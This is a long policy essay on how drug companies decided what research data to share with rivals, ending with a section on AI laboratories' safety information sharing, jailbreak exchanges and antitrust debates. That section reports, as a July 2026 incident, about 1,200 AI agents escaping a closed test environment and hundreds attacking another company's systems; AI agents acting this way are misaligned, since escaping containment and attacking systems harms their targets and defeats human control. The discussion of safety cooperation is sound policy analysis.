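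The Arch2POCM proposal would have gone much further, treating everything through phase 2 as precompetitive. Contreras and Vertinsky describe a plan to remove restrictions on data and intellectual property from essential parts of this research. Arch2POCM does not appear to have run a trial on those terms, and there seems to be no detailed public account of how it ended.

The lack of support from large companies was probably decisive. Stephen Eck of Eli Lilly had objected to making early trials open, arguing that nobody would pay for phase 3 of a drug that any rival could copy. Phase 3 trials are the largest, and many drugs still fail in them, so a sponsor has to pay for failures as well as successes. Without a patent, a sponsor whose drug succeeded might have to share the market with companies that had paid for none of these trials.

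Companies could still use the open compound to find out whether a target works in patients, then design their own patented drugs for it. But they would have to return to the laboratory, and every rival could start at the same time. A company that already had a good compound for the target would have little reason to support the open trial. The antibiotics programme avoided this problem because it let companies keep the drugs they were testing.

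### Why companies shared more

Regulatory acceptance is the best-documented reason companies shared test methods. Companies told the FDA that they were using the kidney tests extensively, and members kept contributing studies after the first qualification. But regulatory acceptance explains less about eTOX, which mainly helped companies judge compounds before they had to submit anything to a regulator. Companies also pooled data from control animals before regulators had agreed to accept it in place of new control animals.

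A common format made donation easier. By the end of 2012, three years after eTOX began, only half of its companies had contributed their first reports. Donations to eTRANSAFE came faster once many studies were in SEND, although the companies also had more experience by then. But the format did little to overcome legal objections, as the 91% figure shows.

The evidence that old compounds lose their sensitivity is weaker. Pognan and colleagues expected restricted studies to become fully shareable over time, but they did not report how many had. Briggs and colleagues point out that a company may still be interested in compounds related to one that failed, and revealing the old structure would help competitors find them. In eTOX, 34% of substances were confidential in late 2012 and 37% in August 2014. Because companies kept adding new substances, these figures don't show whether older ones became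 less sensitive. A count of how many records changed class, and how long that took, would be much better evidence.

Sarntivijai and colleagues describe data sharing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by contributing little and benefiting from what others contribute. Suppose ten companies could each add a study that is worth €20,000 to every other member but exposes its owner to a €50,000 risk. If everyone contributes, each company receives €180,000 in value and comes out €130,000 ahead after subtracting its risk. A company that withholds its study while the others contribute comes out €180,000 ahead.

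An honest broker can make it less risky for companies to contribute data, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to hold data back. The companies used Lhasa again for eTRANSAFE, which suggests they were satisfied with how it had protected their data in eTOX. There also appears to be no public report of a leak. But trusting the broker did not make the companies willing to show most of their data to one another.

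Internal approval may have been as big an obstacle as distrust. In eTOX, some companies required approval for every report, even when they had already shared the compound's structure. Sarntivijai and colleagues recommend that senior managers approve one common legal agreement, with criteria that all partners accept, so that nobody has to seek permission for each study.

The effect of public money is hard to separate from the other causes because all the European projects received some. It paid universities and small firms to organise the data and build models, which no company had much reason to fund for its rivals. Eleven groups applied to run eTOX, one of these projects. The clearest evidence that public money mattered comes from outside safety research, where the European Lead Factory closed after its public funding ended. BioCelerate suggests that companies will also organise some sharing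 through an industry group when the benefits are large enough.

### What companies still keep back

The most sensitive facts in 2021 were a compound's structure, its target and the disease it was meant to treat, all of which companies had always guarded. Companies also withheld some toxicity findings, particularly rare ones and those related to how the drug works. Their caution is understandable, because a rare finding can identify a compound even without its name. But rare findings are also the ones other companies are least likely to have seen themselves.

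The growth of the shared databases only partly shows how far the boundary moved. VICT3R covers far more studies than the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium's members shared, but its records are of animals that never received a drug. The consortium's smaller collection included studies of companies' own drug candidates, which may be more useful for predicting harm. A better measure would be how many studies members can search with the compound's structure included, and how recent those studies are.

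### How to tell that a boundary moved too soon

A Pfizer executive quoted by Contreras and Vertinsky thought that areas his company treated as competitive could eventually become precompetitive. This has partly happened with old toxicity results, which mostly stayed in company archives until 2010, but not with the structures and targets of current projects. He was predicting what companies might choose to do, which leaves open whether they should.

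A fall in the number of companies doing their own research on a subject would be one sign that the boundary had moved too early. If eight companies had separate programmes on a type of liver injury before a consortium began and only two had them five years later, patients might have lost more from the closed programmes than they gained from the shared one. Members would need to count the programmes before the consortium began, and ask any companies that closed theirs why they did so.

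Another sign would be rivals copying the structures a company had released. Frankel and colleagues linked drug candidates to similar later drugs. Economists could use the same method to test whether releasing a structure leads to more close copies than keeping a comparable one secret. Some copying might be good for patients, but if owners then stopped contributing new compounds, the consortium would have moved faster than its members could accept.

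The more serious danger with safety methods is that every company might make the same mistake. Suppose dosed rats average 60 on a liver test and untreated rats in the same laboratory would average 45. If the virtual controls average 58 because they come from older studies that used a different procedure, toxicologists at every company using the same pool could easily miss the injury. Pognan and colleagues expected companies to run real and virtual control groups in parallel for several years before health authorities accepted the replacement, which would give the companies a chance to find such errors.

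## How patient-level trial data moved from trade secret to shared resource

While toxicologists were pooling animal studies, drug companies began to share the records of their human trials, which they had mostly treated as trade secrets until about 2010. The science writer Dimond describes "institutionalized secrecy" around development data. According to Alzforum's *DC*, when an Alzheimer's trial failed, the data typically stayed with the company and the FDA, so nobody else learned from them.

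Companies kept two kinds of trial information secret. A clinical study report describes how a company ran a trial and what it found, often in more than 1,000 pages. Patient-level data are each participant's records, such as age, laboratory results, drug levels in the blood and side effects.

By the time a drug reaches large trials, competitors can usually find out its structure. They could also learn from a study report which doses the company tried and which measurements showed a benefit, and with patient records they could run their own analyses. If an arthritis drug failed overall but worked in patients with a certain blood marker, a rival with a similar drug could run its next trial only in those patients, using a discovery the first company had paid for.

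Companies also worried that a competitor might use their data to get its own product approved. *Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing*, by the American and European industry associations PhRMA and EFPIA, calls this "free riding" on an investment that averages $2.6 billion per drug, including failures. The associations were particularly concerned about applications to regulators outside the United States and the EU.

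### Control arms as a place to start

Companies had much less to lose by sharing records from the control arm, the participants who receive a placebo or standard treatment instead of the new drug. These records show how a disease progresses and how people respond to a placebo, but they reveal little about the new drug.

In June 2010 the Coalition Against Major Diseases, a consortium run by the Critical Path Institute, released records of more than 4,000 Alzheimer's patients from 11 company trials. The coalition's *Public Release of Alzheimer's Clinical Trial Data By Pharmaceutical Researchers* describes these records as the first database of combined trials that companies had openly shared, and says that members share "pre-competitive data". *Development of a unified clinical trial database for Alzheimer's disease* (Stephenson, Bain and colleagues, 2014) explains that the coalition built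 the database from control-arm data. Member companies also agreed to use the same data format in future applications for drug approval.

Goldman and colleagues report that the database had grown to over 6,000 patients by 2013. It now holds data on 12,811 patients from 36 trials. According to Critical Path Institute's *Critical Path For Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) Database*, it includes limited data on patients who took the new drugs, but not the drugs' exact names. Outside researchers can apply for access.

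The institute publishes a list of contributing trials, but its agreements with the companies forbid it to reveal which patients came from which trial. An analyst who finds something odd therefore can't look up the trial's protocol for an explanation. A determined user might still match some records to a trial by its length and the timing of visits, but would mostly learn about people who never took the company's drug.

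Researchers used the records to simulate trials. Rogers, Qiu and colleagues (2012), researchers at a consulting firm, Pfizer and the Critical Path Institute, combined them with data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative and published studies in a single model. A company can use such a model to test different trial lengths and patient numbers on a computer before enrolling anyone.

Better planning matters because a trial that is too small can miss a real effect, and one that is too large wastes money and patients' time. A standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is:

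n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the improvement the company hopes to see, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' scores vary. The factor of 15.7 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A company hoping for a 2.5-point improvement on a memory test would need 251 patients per group if it assumed that σ was 10, but only 161 if pooled records showed that σ was 8 in the patients it planned to enrol.

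Better trial design had not produced many new Alzheimer's drugs, and it cannot make an ineffective drug work. *Effective Data Sharing as a Conduit for Advancing Medical Product Development* gives a failure rate of 99.6% for Alzheimer's drugs from 2002 to 2012, and suggests that some promising ones may have failed because their trials could not detect an effect. Still, Sivakumaran, Priest and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) Consortium*, say that the consortium's record of building tools that meet regulators' standards motivates companies to contribute data. Most of them work for the institute, so they have an interest in saying this.

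### Cancer records and a members-only pool

Project Data Sphere did something similar for cancer. The CEO Roundtable on Cancer, the non-profit behind the model contract clauses mentioned earlier, set it up in 2012. It collected more than 150 data sets covering over 100,000 patients, and *Effective Data Sharing* counts 81 publications that used them.

Its access rules are fairly relaxed, since researchers with an approved proposal can download the data. *A patient-level data meta-analysis of standard-of-care treatments*, for example, compared existing treatments using the control arms of eight prostate cancer trials (4,127 patients). *Community mining of open clinical trial data* (Laajala, Guinney and Costello, 2017) discusses an open competition to predict patients' survival time from the platform's prostate cancer data.

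Contributors must mask or remove some demographic details before uploading data. This protects patients but makes the data less useful for studying health differences between social groups. *Data Integration Innovations to Enhance Analytic Utility of Clinical Trial Content* tries to solve this problem by adding information from other sources.

TransCelerate kept its pool of trial data for members. It launched the project in 2014, and eleven companies were taking part when Alsumidaie interviewed the project's leader, a Pfizer scientist. By December 2020 the pool held data on more than 95,000 patients, according to TransCelerate (2020). Members can use the data for purposes such as designing studies, understanding particular groups of patients and adding to the control arm of a new trial.

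| | Alzheimer's database | Project Data Sphere | TransCelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 |
| Patients | 12,811 | Over 100,000 | Over 95,000 in 2020 |
| Who can use it | Members and approved outsiders | Approved researchers | Member companies |
| Main use | Simulating trials | Comparing treatments and predicting survival | Planning trials and adding to control arms |

TransCelerate's chief executive said that about 30 shared databases had allowed one large study to be cancelled and another to enrol half as many patients, according to *TransCelerate Progress on Trial Efficiencies Unimpeded by Pharma Regulators* (Brennan, 2016). He said he could not name the cancelled study because the information was proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

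The number of patients in such a pool also overstates how many have the data needed to answer a particular question. *Assessment of Placebo Response in Objective and Subjective Outcome Measures* used TransCelerate's records to study how pain and two blood measures of inflammation changed in rheumatoid arthritis patients. Nine companies had contributed to the database by then, but only five trials had all the measurements the study needed. Companies chose what to contribute, so those five may not be typical.

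The members-only rule raises a competition problem that the open databases avoid. If a large member company can replace 100 control patients with old records, a small rival outside the group has to recruit and pay for 100 more people.

### How Europe opened the study reports

Control-arm databases left the results for the new drugs themselves mostly closed. Companies opened those under pressure, much of it from Europe.

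In 2007, two Danish researchers asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, for its study reports on two anti-obesity drugs. The agency refused, citing the companies' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who sided with them. In late 2010, the EMA adopted a policy of releasing such documents on request.

AbbVie and InterMune sued the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 2013 to stop it from releasing study reports on their drugs. Rival drug companies as well as academics had asked for the documents. A judge in Luxembourg ordered the EMA to withhold the reports while the cases continued, but the orders were overturned on appeal that November. AbbVie dropped its suit in 2014 after agreeing with the EMA on a redacted version. Neither case produced a ruling on whether study reports are confidential.

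Meanwhile the EMA decided to publish reports without waiting for requests. Its board adopted the policy on 2 October 2014, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The policy covers applications that companies submitted from January 2015, and the agency began publishing in October 2016. In the first year it released 54 sets of documents on 50 medicines.

According to its *Clinical data publication*, the European Medicines Agency publishes study reports, trial protocols, statistical methods and summaries of the evidence, even if it rejects the drug or the company withdraws its application. Rivals can therefore learn from a failed application, including why the evidence fell short. Anyone can read the reports after registering, though the terms of use forbid using them to support another company's application for approval.

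A company can ask the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to redact commercially confidential passages, but it has to justify each redaction. The agency generally does not consider clinical data confidential. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that the agency rejected most of the proposed redactions, and passes on a Janssen official's advice to leave sensitive information out of study reports. That would make publication easier, but reports written with competitors in mind may be less informative for other readers.

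The companies even cooperated on how to disclose study reports. CenterWatch's *TransCelerate BioPharma launches two new global initiatives* describes a joint project to agree on the best ways to remove personal details from the reports.

The EU's Court of Justice settled the main legal question on 22 January 2020, when it rejected a general presumption of confidentiality that would have let the EMA refuse a request without examining each page. PTC Therapeutics had argued for the presumption to keep a study report on its muscular dystrophy drug confidential, and MSD Animal Health had argued for it to protect toxicity studies of a veterinary drug. One of the court's legal advisers had recommended accepting it.

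The court refused, holding that a company has to identify the passages it wants to protect and explain how releasing them would damage its commercial interests. A hypothetical risk is not enough. After these rulings, a company could no longer treat a whole study report as a trade secret in the EU just because it had paid for the trial.

### The industry's own terms

PhRMA and EFPIA published their principles for sharing clinical trial data in 2013, while the EMA was still working on its publication policy. Companies may have hoped that sharing data voluntarily would leave them more control than being legally required to. *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* (Modi, Kichenadasse and colleagues, 2023) reports that eighteen of the twenty largest drug companies by revenue now belong to one or both associations.

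From January 2014, the companies committed themselves to:

- give qualified researchers patient-level data on request, for drugs and uses approved in both the United States and the EU
- publish at least a synopsis of each study report after approval
- give trial participants a summary of the results
- state publicly that they have procedures for sharing data
- submit at least all phase 3 results for publication, whether positive or negative

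The EMA released study reports to everyone, including rival companies, but did not release patient records. The industry offered to share those records, though not with competitors. Its principles give the answer "No" to the question of whether companies are committing to share such data with competitors.

The June 2023 revision kept the same five commitments. It expressly lets companies use shared platforms to handle requests, and requires that their review boards include people independent of the company. Four months later, Modi and colleagues went much further, asking that the data behind a drug's approval be open to requests immediately, even if the company was still following the patients, and that full study reports be available for anyone to download. They also wanted independent panels to decide whether a request was legitimate, with the company deciding only whether the trial was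 eligible for sharing.

### How a researcher gets the records

Three platforms handle many of the requests. ClinicalStudyDataRequest has accepted proposals since May 2013 and serves several companies. The Yale University Open Data Access Project, or YODA, has handled requests for Johnson & Johnson's trials since 2014. Vivli, a non-profit that calls itself a "neutral broker", has 59 data contributors. The details differ, but a request usually goes through these steps:

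1. **Search.** The researcher looks for suitable trials, and can ask about ones that the platform does not list.
2. **Request.** The researcher submits a hypothesis, an analysis plan and a plan for publication, and discloses the team's qualifications, funding and conflicts of interest, including any competitive use of the data.
3. **Review.** The company or platform checks that the trial is eligible, and reviewers assess the science. At YODA the reviewers decide on access, as Johnson & Johnson explains, while Vivli applies each contributor's own requirements.
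4. **Agreement.** The researcher promises not to identify patients, pass on the data or use them for another purpose. A company may also forbid commercial use.
5. **Analysis.** The researcher usually works in a secure online workspace. Some contributors to Vivli allow downloads.
6. **Publication.** The platform expects the researcher to publish the results.

The workspace lets researchers use trial records without taking them away, roughly as the European Lead Factory's software did for compounds. Future of Privacy Forum (2023) reports that YODA's users connect to their workspace through a private network, at considerable expense to Johnson & Johnson.

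Getting access is slow. For proposals submitted to ClinicalStudyDataRequest in 2021, the median time from submission to access was five months, though this is based on only four proposals. According to the site, the causes of delay included universities' own legal reviews and unanswered questions, so the companies were not responsible for all of it.

| Platform | Figures as of | Requests | Approved | Publications |
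|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalStudyDataRequest | April 2024 | 757 | 484 | 129 |
| YODA | January 2025 | Not stated | 431 | 157 |
| Vivli | October 2026 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 646 |

These figures come from ClinicalStudyDataRequest's *Metrics* (2024), Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025) and Vivli (2026).

Demand for shared trial data was weak at first. An early study, reported in Applied Clinical Trials, found that three platforms offered 3,255 trials but had received only 234 proposals. Demand has since grown quickly. Vivli had received about 621 requests by November 2022, according to Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022), and more than three times as many by October 2026.

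Many approved projects have not led to a publication. Of the 484 teams approved at ClinicalStudyDataRequest, 384 signed an agreement and 129 had published by spring 2024, although some were still working. Joseph Ross, who co-directs YODA, told Clinical Leader that many early users treated the data as an "extra" project and often failed to finish. YODA now checks every year whether teams are still active. Researchers withdrew 865 requests to Vivli, about three times as many as the platform's contributors denied.

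### Whom the companies refuse

Vivli publishes the reasons for refusals, which show unusually clearly what companies now decline to share. The table uses a list Vivli updated in April 2026 and counts each company's refusal of a request separately. It omits several reasons, such as the trial never having collected the requested data.

| Reason | Entries |
|---|---|
| Legal, contractual or consent restrictions | 74 |
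| Outside the company's sharing policy | 40 |
| Clash with the company's own publication plans | 25 |
| Commercial aim or use in a lawsuit | 16 |
| Conflict of interest and competitive risk | 15 |
| Risk of identifying a patient | 10 |

Companies openly cited competitive risk fairly rarely, and AbbVie accounted for six of the 15 entries. One of the six was a request to study delayed responses to adalimumab in Crohn's disease. AbbVie had gone to court in 2013 to protect study reports on the same drug.

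The categories are not very reliable, however. When four companies refused the same request for data on solid tumours, Bayer cited competitive risk, while Astellas, AstraZeneca and Bristol Myers Squibb said the request was outside their policies. Sanofi refused a request to study whether enzyme replacement therapies for Pompe disease, a rare muscle disorder, were worth their cost. It said the study was not in patients' best interests, but Sanofi sells such a therapy, and an independent panel might have judged the request differently.

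Formal proposals alone make the companies look more open than they were, because some refusals happen before a researcher can submit one. By September 2022, researchers had asked ClinicalStudyDataRequest about roughly 1,800 trials that it did not list, and the companies had turned down more than 1,000. By 2024, only two formal proposals had failed because of a conflict of interest or competitive risk.

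*Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* reports that when Johnson & Johnson's trials were unavailable, the most common reasons were that they were phase 1 studies in healthy volunteers, had finished less than 18 months before, or involved a drug that regulators had not yet approved.

### What remains closed in 2026

Patient-level data are often hardest to obtain for the newest drugs. Modi and colleagues report that about half of the data supporting newly registered medicines were not open to request. For 115 cancer drugs the FDA approved over ten years, more than half of the supporting trials were ineligible for data requests. For nivolumab, pembrolizumab and pomalidomide, three of the best-selling cancer drugs, 90% of the trials were ineligible. The companies' reasons included ongoing patient follow-up, long embargoes and consent forms that did not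 clearly allow sharing.

Some records may have to stay closed. In a trial of 25 people with a rare disease, a neighbour might recognise a participant from her age, country and dates of treatment. The industry principles allow companies to withhold patient-level data when it is reasonably likely that a participant could be re-identified. Vivli's list suggests that companies seldom use this exception, but researchers may avoid requesting data they expect a company to refuse.

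Europe's publication policy was also interrupted when the EMA, short of resources, stopped publishing reports on most new drugs for several years. It kept publishing them for COVID-19 medicines. It resumed with drugs containing new active substances that its experts gave an opinion on from September 2023. Instem's *Navigating the New EMA Policy 0070 Step 2* says the agency widened the policy in May 2025. The agency revised its questions and answers for companies that July.

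The EMA's policy still excludes patient-level data, even after its 2025 expansion, according to Certara, a consultancy that helps companies prepare their documents. The agency had planned since 2014 to publish these data later, but when it relaunched the policy it suggested that this was unlikely to happen soon, according to Mondaq.

Companies can still black out passages whose release would harm their economic interests, but Certara says the European Medicines Agency will reject redactions of whole pages or of information that is already public. The agency's *Summary of changes to the External guidance* adds a temporary exception for interim results from trials that are still blinded, meaning that participants or researchers do not yet know who is receiving which treatment. This protects the trial, because people who saw early results might behave differently.

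A separate EU regulation, which has applied since January 2022, requires information on trials in the EU to be published whether or not the drug reaches the market. If the company applies for approval, the study reports must be published too.

The United States requires less of companies. In 2023 Modi and colleagues found that the FDA had no policy of sharing study reports and encouraged companies to release them voluntarily. They also found no American or European rule requiring companies to share patient-level data. Since January 2023 the NIH has required researchers it funds to plan for data sharing, but most drug companies' trials do not depend on its grants.

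### Did sharing weaken the incentive to invest?

PhRMA and EFPIA argue that companies will not make decades-long investments if competitors can use the results for free. The argument is plausible, but the associations support it with figures on the cost and risk of developing drugs. These figures show that companies have a lot to lose, but they don't show that sharing has reduced investment. There appears to be no published study that tests whether sharing patient-level data affects investment.

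Cunningham and colleagues found that phase 2 trials slowed after the US adopted a stricter reporting rule, which is the closest evidence on how sharing data affects rivals' timing. That rule required companies to post summary results publicly. The three platforms have approved nearly 2,000 requests for patient-level data, but mostly for drugs already on sale, so their effect on rivals' timing is probably smaller.

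The platforms cannot settle the matter, because companies can refuse access to competitors. Companies keep contributing trials, which suggests that they have found academic access tolerable, but this is little evidence of what would happen if rivals could use the same records. The EMA's publication policy would make a better test, since rivals can read the study reports. Economists could compare how much companies invested in new uses of existing drugs before and after July 2015, when the policy began to cover applications for such uses. They would need to allow for the years in which the agency published almost nothing, and for companies that started their trials long before they knew the reports would become public.

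## Which of these practices AI laboratories could adopt

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, hosted a study of collaborations between drug companies, an early link between precompetitive research and AI safety. By late 2026 the companies building the most capable AI models were sharing some safety information and arguing in public about whether competition law let them do more.

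An AI laboratory's closest equivalent to a secret compound is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The laboratory's pipeline is the models it is training or planning, with their release dates. Evidence that a model can do something dangerous is a little like a toxicity result. But a report that a chemical group injures the kidney helps only people who want to avoid the injury, while a report on how to get past a model's safeguards also helps attackers.

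### What the laboratories already share

Much of the formal sharing takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), its executive director told a congressional subcommittee that the forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The director said the forum had also allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

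In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction

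The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that its members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also produced guidance and test data for prompts that could come from a legitimate scientist or an attacker. The *Progress Update* doesn't report how much members exchanged or who contributed it, so outsiders can't tell whether one or two companies supply most of the information.

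The categories work like a drug consortium's list of permitted contributions, and laboratories can share information in all of them without disclosing prices or launch dates. "Capabilities of concern" is the riskiest category, because a laboratory may first see a dangerous capability in a model it has not announced, and reporting the capability could reveal the model.

The forum also leaves out some important companies. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, and neither is any start-up, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models.

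The forum's members have been more cautious about distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. US companies say Chinese laboratories have done this to their models on an industrial scale, and the copies usually lack the original safeguards. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (April 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against it. But Meserole testified that members had been careful even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that because of antitrust concerns they had not discussed how to counter it.

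### The request for a waiver

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the incident in a September 12 essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed three steps, according to the US law firm Holland & Knight. First, laboratories would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. Finally, governments would seek a global agreement.

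According to The Indian Express, Amodei wrote that the US government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". AI companies may have wanted more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted to keep new competitors out. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. But Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow cooperation on safety, and said any laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq.

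Two former enforcers also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous or defective products.

The industry was divided. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to discuss it with them. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver.

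These people were partly answering different questions. Lehane and Kanter defended conversations about safety, while Ferguson and Gomez worried about what large companies might agree to once they had permission. Nobody in the exchange seems to have claimed that US law forbids one laboratory from telling another about a jailbreak.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake. It also uses the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. If courts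 accept that argument, companies will have a reason not to ask for legal clarity in public.

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, which focused more on legislation. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that his suggestions to Congress included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories could afford the costs but start-ups could not. Axios counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after the first essay. The Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety in September but does not appear to have issued any by the end of November.

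### Joint safety research and agreements on pace

Amodei's second step includes some measures drug consortia took routinely and others they never had to justify. For example, companies might agree that a model able to break into software at a certain rate must pass specified safety checks before anyone develops it further or releases it. They might also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

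Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat such an agreement as a limit on output, which is illegal per se if its only purpose is to restrict competition. Companies that agree to pay for safety research together but set their own timetables are in a much better position. The table applies this distinction to three laboratories worried about models breaking into company networks.

| What the three agree | How it would probably look to a court |
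|---|---|
| To develop a test for this ability | Joint research |
| To run the same test and publish the scores | A common standard, lawful if it does not unfairly exclude others |
| To tell one another when a model fails, and decide separately what to do | An exchange of information, risky if it reveals an unreleased product |
| Not to release a model that fails | A restriction on products, which needs a strong justification |
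| Not to start training a larger model before an agreed date | A limit on output |

The last two rows resemble the US and European carmakers' agreements on pollution controls more than anything in the record of drug consortia. Drug companies had less need of such agreements because the FDA requires all of them to run trials, so none can get ahead by skipping them. US government reviews of AI models before release are voluntary, so a laboratory that waits for a review may lose customers to one that doesn't.

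This seriously limits what AI laboratories can learn from the drug industry. Suppose each of three laboratories would spend two more months testing if it knew the others would too. After a shared test, all three might be convinced that their models are dangerous and still not know whether the others will wait. Some delays happen without that assurance. Anthropic recently postponed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. Competition law allows a company to make that decision alone, but one under more commercial pressure might not.

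A legal requirement would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying a law instead of an agreement with one another. It would also apply to laboratories that refuse to cooperate. Sacks's objection about cost would remain. Congress could weaken it by exempting small models, though safety advocates point out that small models can be dangerous too.

Joint research can also affect competition if members use it to set the conditions for releasing models. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a commentary on the newsletter aicentral, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can reach the market. This is a good reason to let outsiders help design the tests, but a weaker objection to sharing them, since a small laboratory might otherwise have to develop its own.

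### Does joint safety research need a new law?

Supporters of a new law begin their argument with an earlier dispute over cybersecurity. Lawyers had been advising companies that telling competitors about cyberattacks might raise antitrust concerns. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement covered technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, and distinguished this from prices, output and business plans. In December 2015 Congress went further and passed a law stating that companies do not violate antitrust law by sharing certain information for cybersecurity purposes.

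Just Security argues that AI safety now needs the same two steps. Getting a business review letter often takes months, which is too slow for this work. The cooperative research statute is generally unavailable because researchers who need to exchange a warning have no formal contract. Careful legal review also takes time, which deters busy researchers from asking for permission, and small companies can afford even less legal review. New guidance from the agencies would help, but it could not stop suits by private plaintiffs or claims under state law.

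In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill along these lines with two members of the House. It would protect companies that share information or help one another to reduce certain serious risks from AI. The risks include help with making weapons, threats to critical infrastructure, the loss of human control over AI, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.

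A company that relied on the bill would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce one of these risks. It would also need internal controls on other uses of what it learned. The Just Security article is advocacy as well as analysis, because its writers developed an earlier version of the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the bill.

On the other side, Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave companies more room than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce poll said that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. The forum's members have already exchanged jailbreaks and vulnerabilities without a new law,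 which counts against the claim that companies need one before they can share.

The argument from speed is right about review letters but less convincing about the research statute, because a venture only has to give notice, not wait for approval. Two researchers who have never worked together can't use the statute to send an urgent warning. But a standing group could sign one agreement, file a notice, and then exchange many warnings under it. The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium similarly used one general agreement and wrote a narrower scope for each piece of work.

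It is also hard to tell how much the fear of antitrust law has limited sharing. Much of the evidence comes from the laboratories' own statements and from off-the-record remarks about their lawyers. The laboratories had other reasons to hold back, including rivalry, as Just Security acknowledges. If a laboratory still didn't share after its lawyers had approved a project, that would suggest the law was not the main obstacle.

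Technical safety research doesn't seem to need an antitrust exemption. Clear guidance and quick answers from the agencies would remove much of the doubt, and a law limited to technical information, like the 2015 cybersecurity law, would also protect companies from private suits. The Schiff–Banks bill goes further and covers coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a delay, and the department could ask a court to stop it. Those safeguards are useful, but allowing coordinated delays is a much larger decision than the one Congress made for cybersecurity, and Congress should debate it separately from the sharing of jailbreaks.

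A US waiver would not protect the laboratories in Europe, where telling competitors about future product features can be unlawful by object under Article 101.

### A scope clause for AI safety

The forum's three categories cover what members may share, but a researcher also needs to know what to withhold. The table is a possible scope clause for a group formed to find and reduce dangers to the public from its members' models. "Brokered" means the details go only to an honest broker.

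| Information | Treatment | What other members receive |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Shared | The method and scoring rules, with some test questions held back |
| Incident reports | Brokered | What went wrong, how the company noticed and what fixed it |
| Vulnerability details | Shared with security staff | Enough to reproduce the problem and repair it |
| Safety training results | Brokered | What worked, how well and what it made worse |
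| Model weights | Excluded | Nothing |
| Capability forecasts | Excluded | Nothing about a member's future models |
| Release dates | Excluded | Nothing before the public announcement |

Evaluation methods are the easiest thing to share, much as laboratory methods were for the drug companies. A test for whether a model deceives its users reveals little about how a laboratory built its models. The broker should keep some of the test questions secret, because a model trained on them would get a misleadingly high score.

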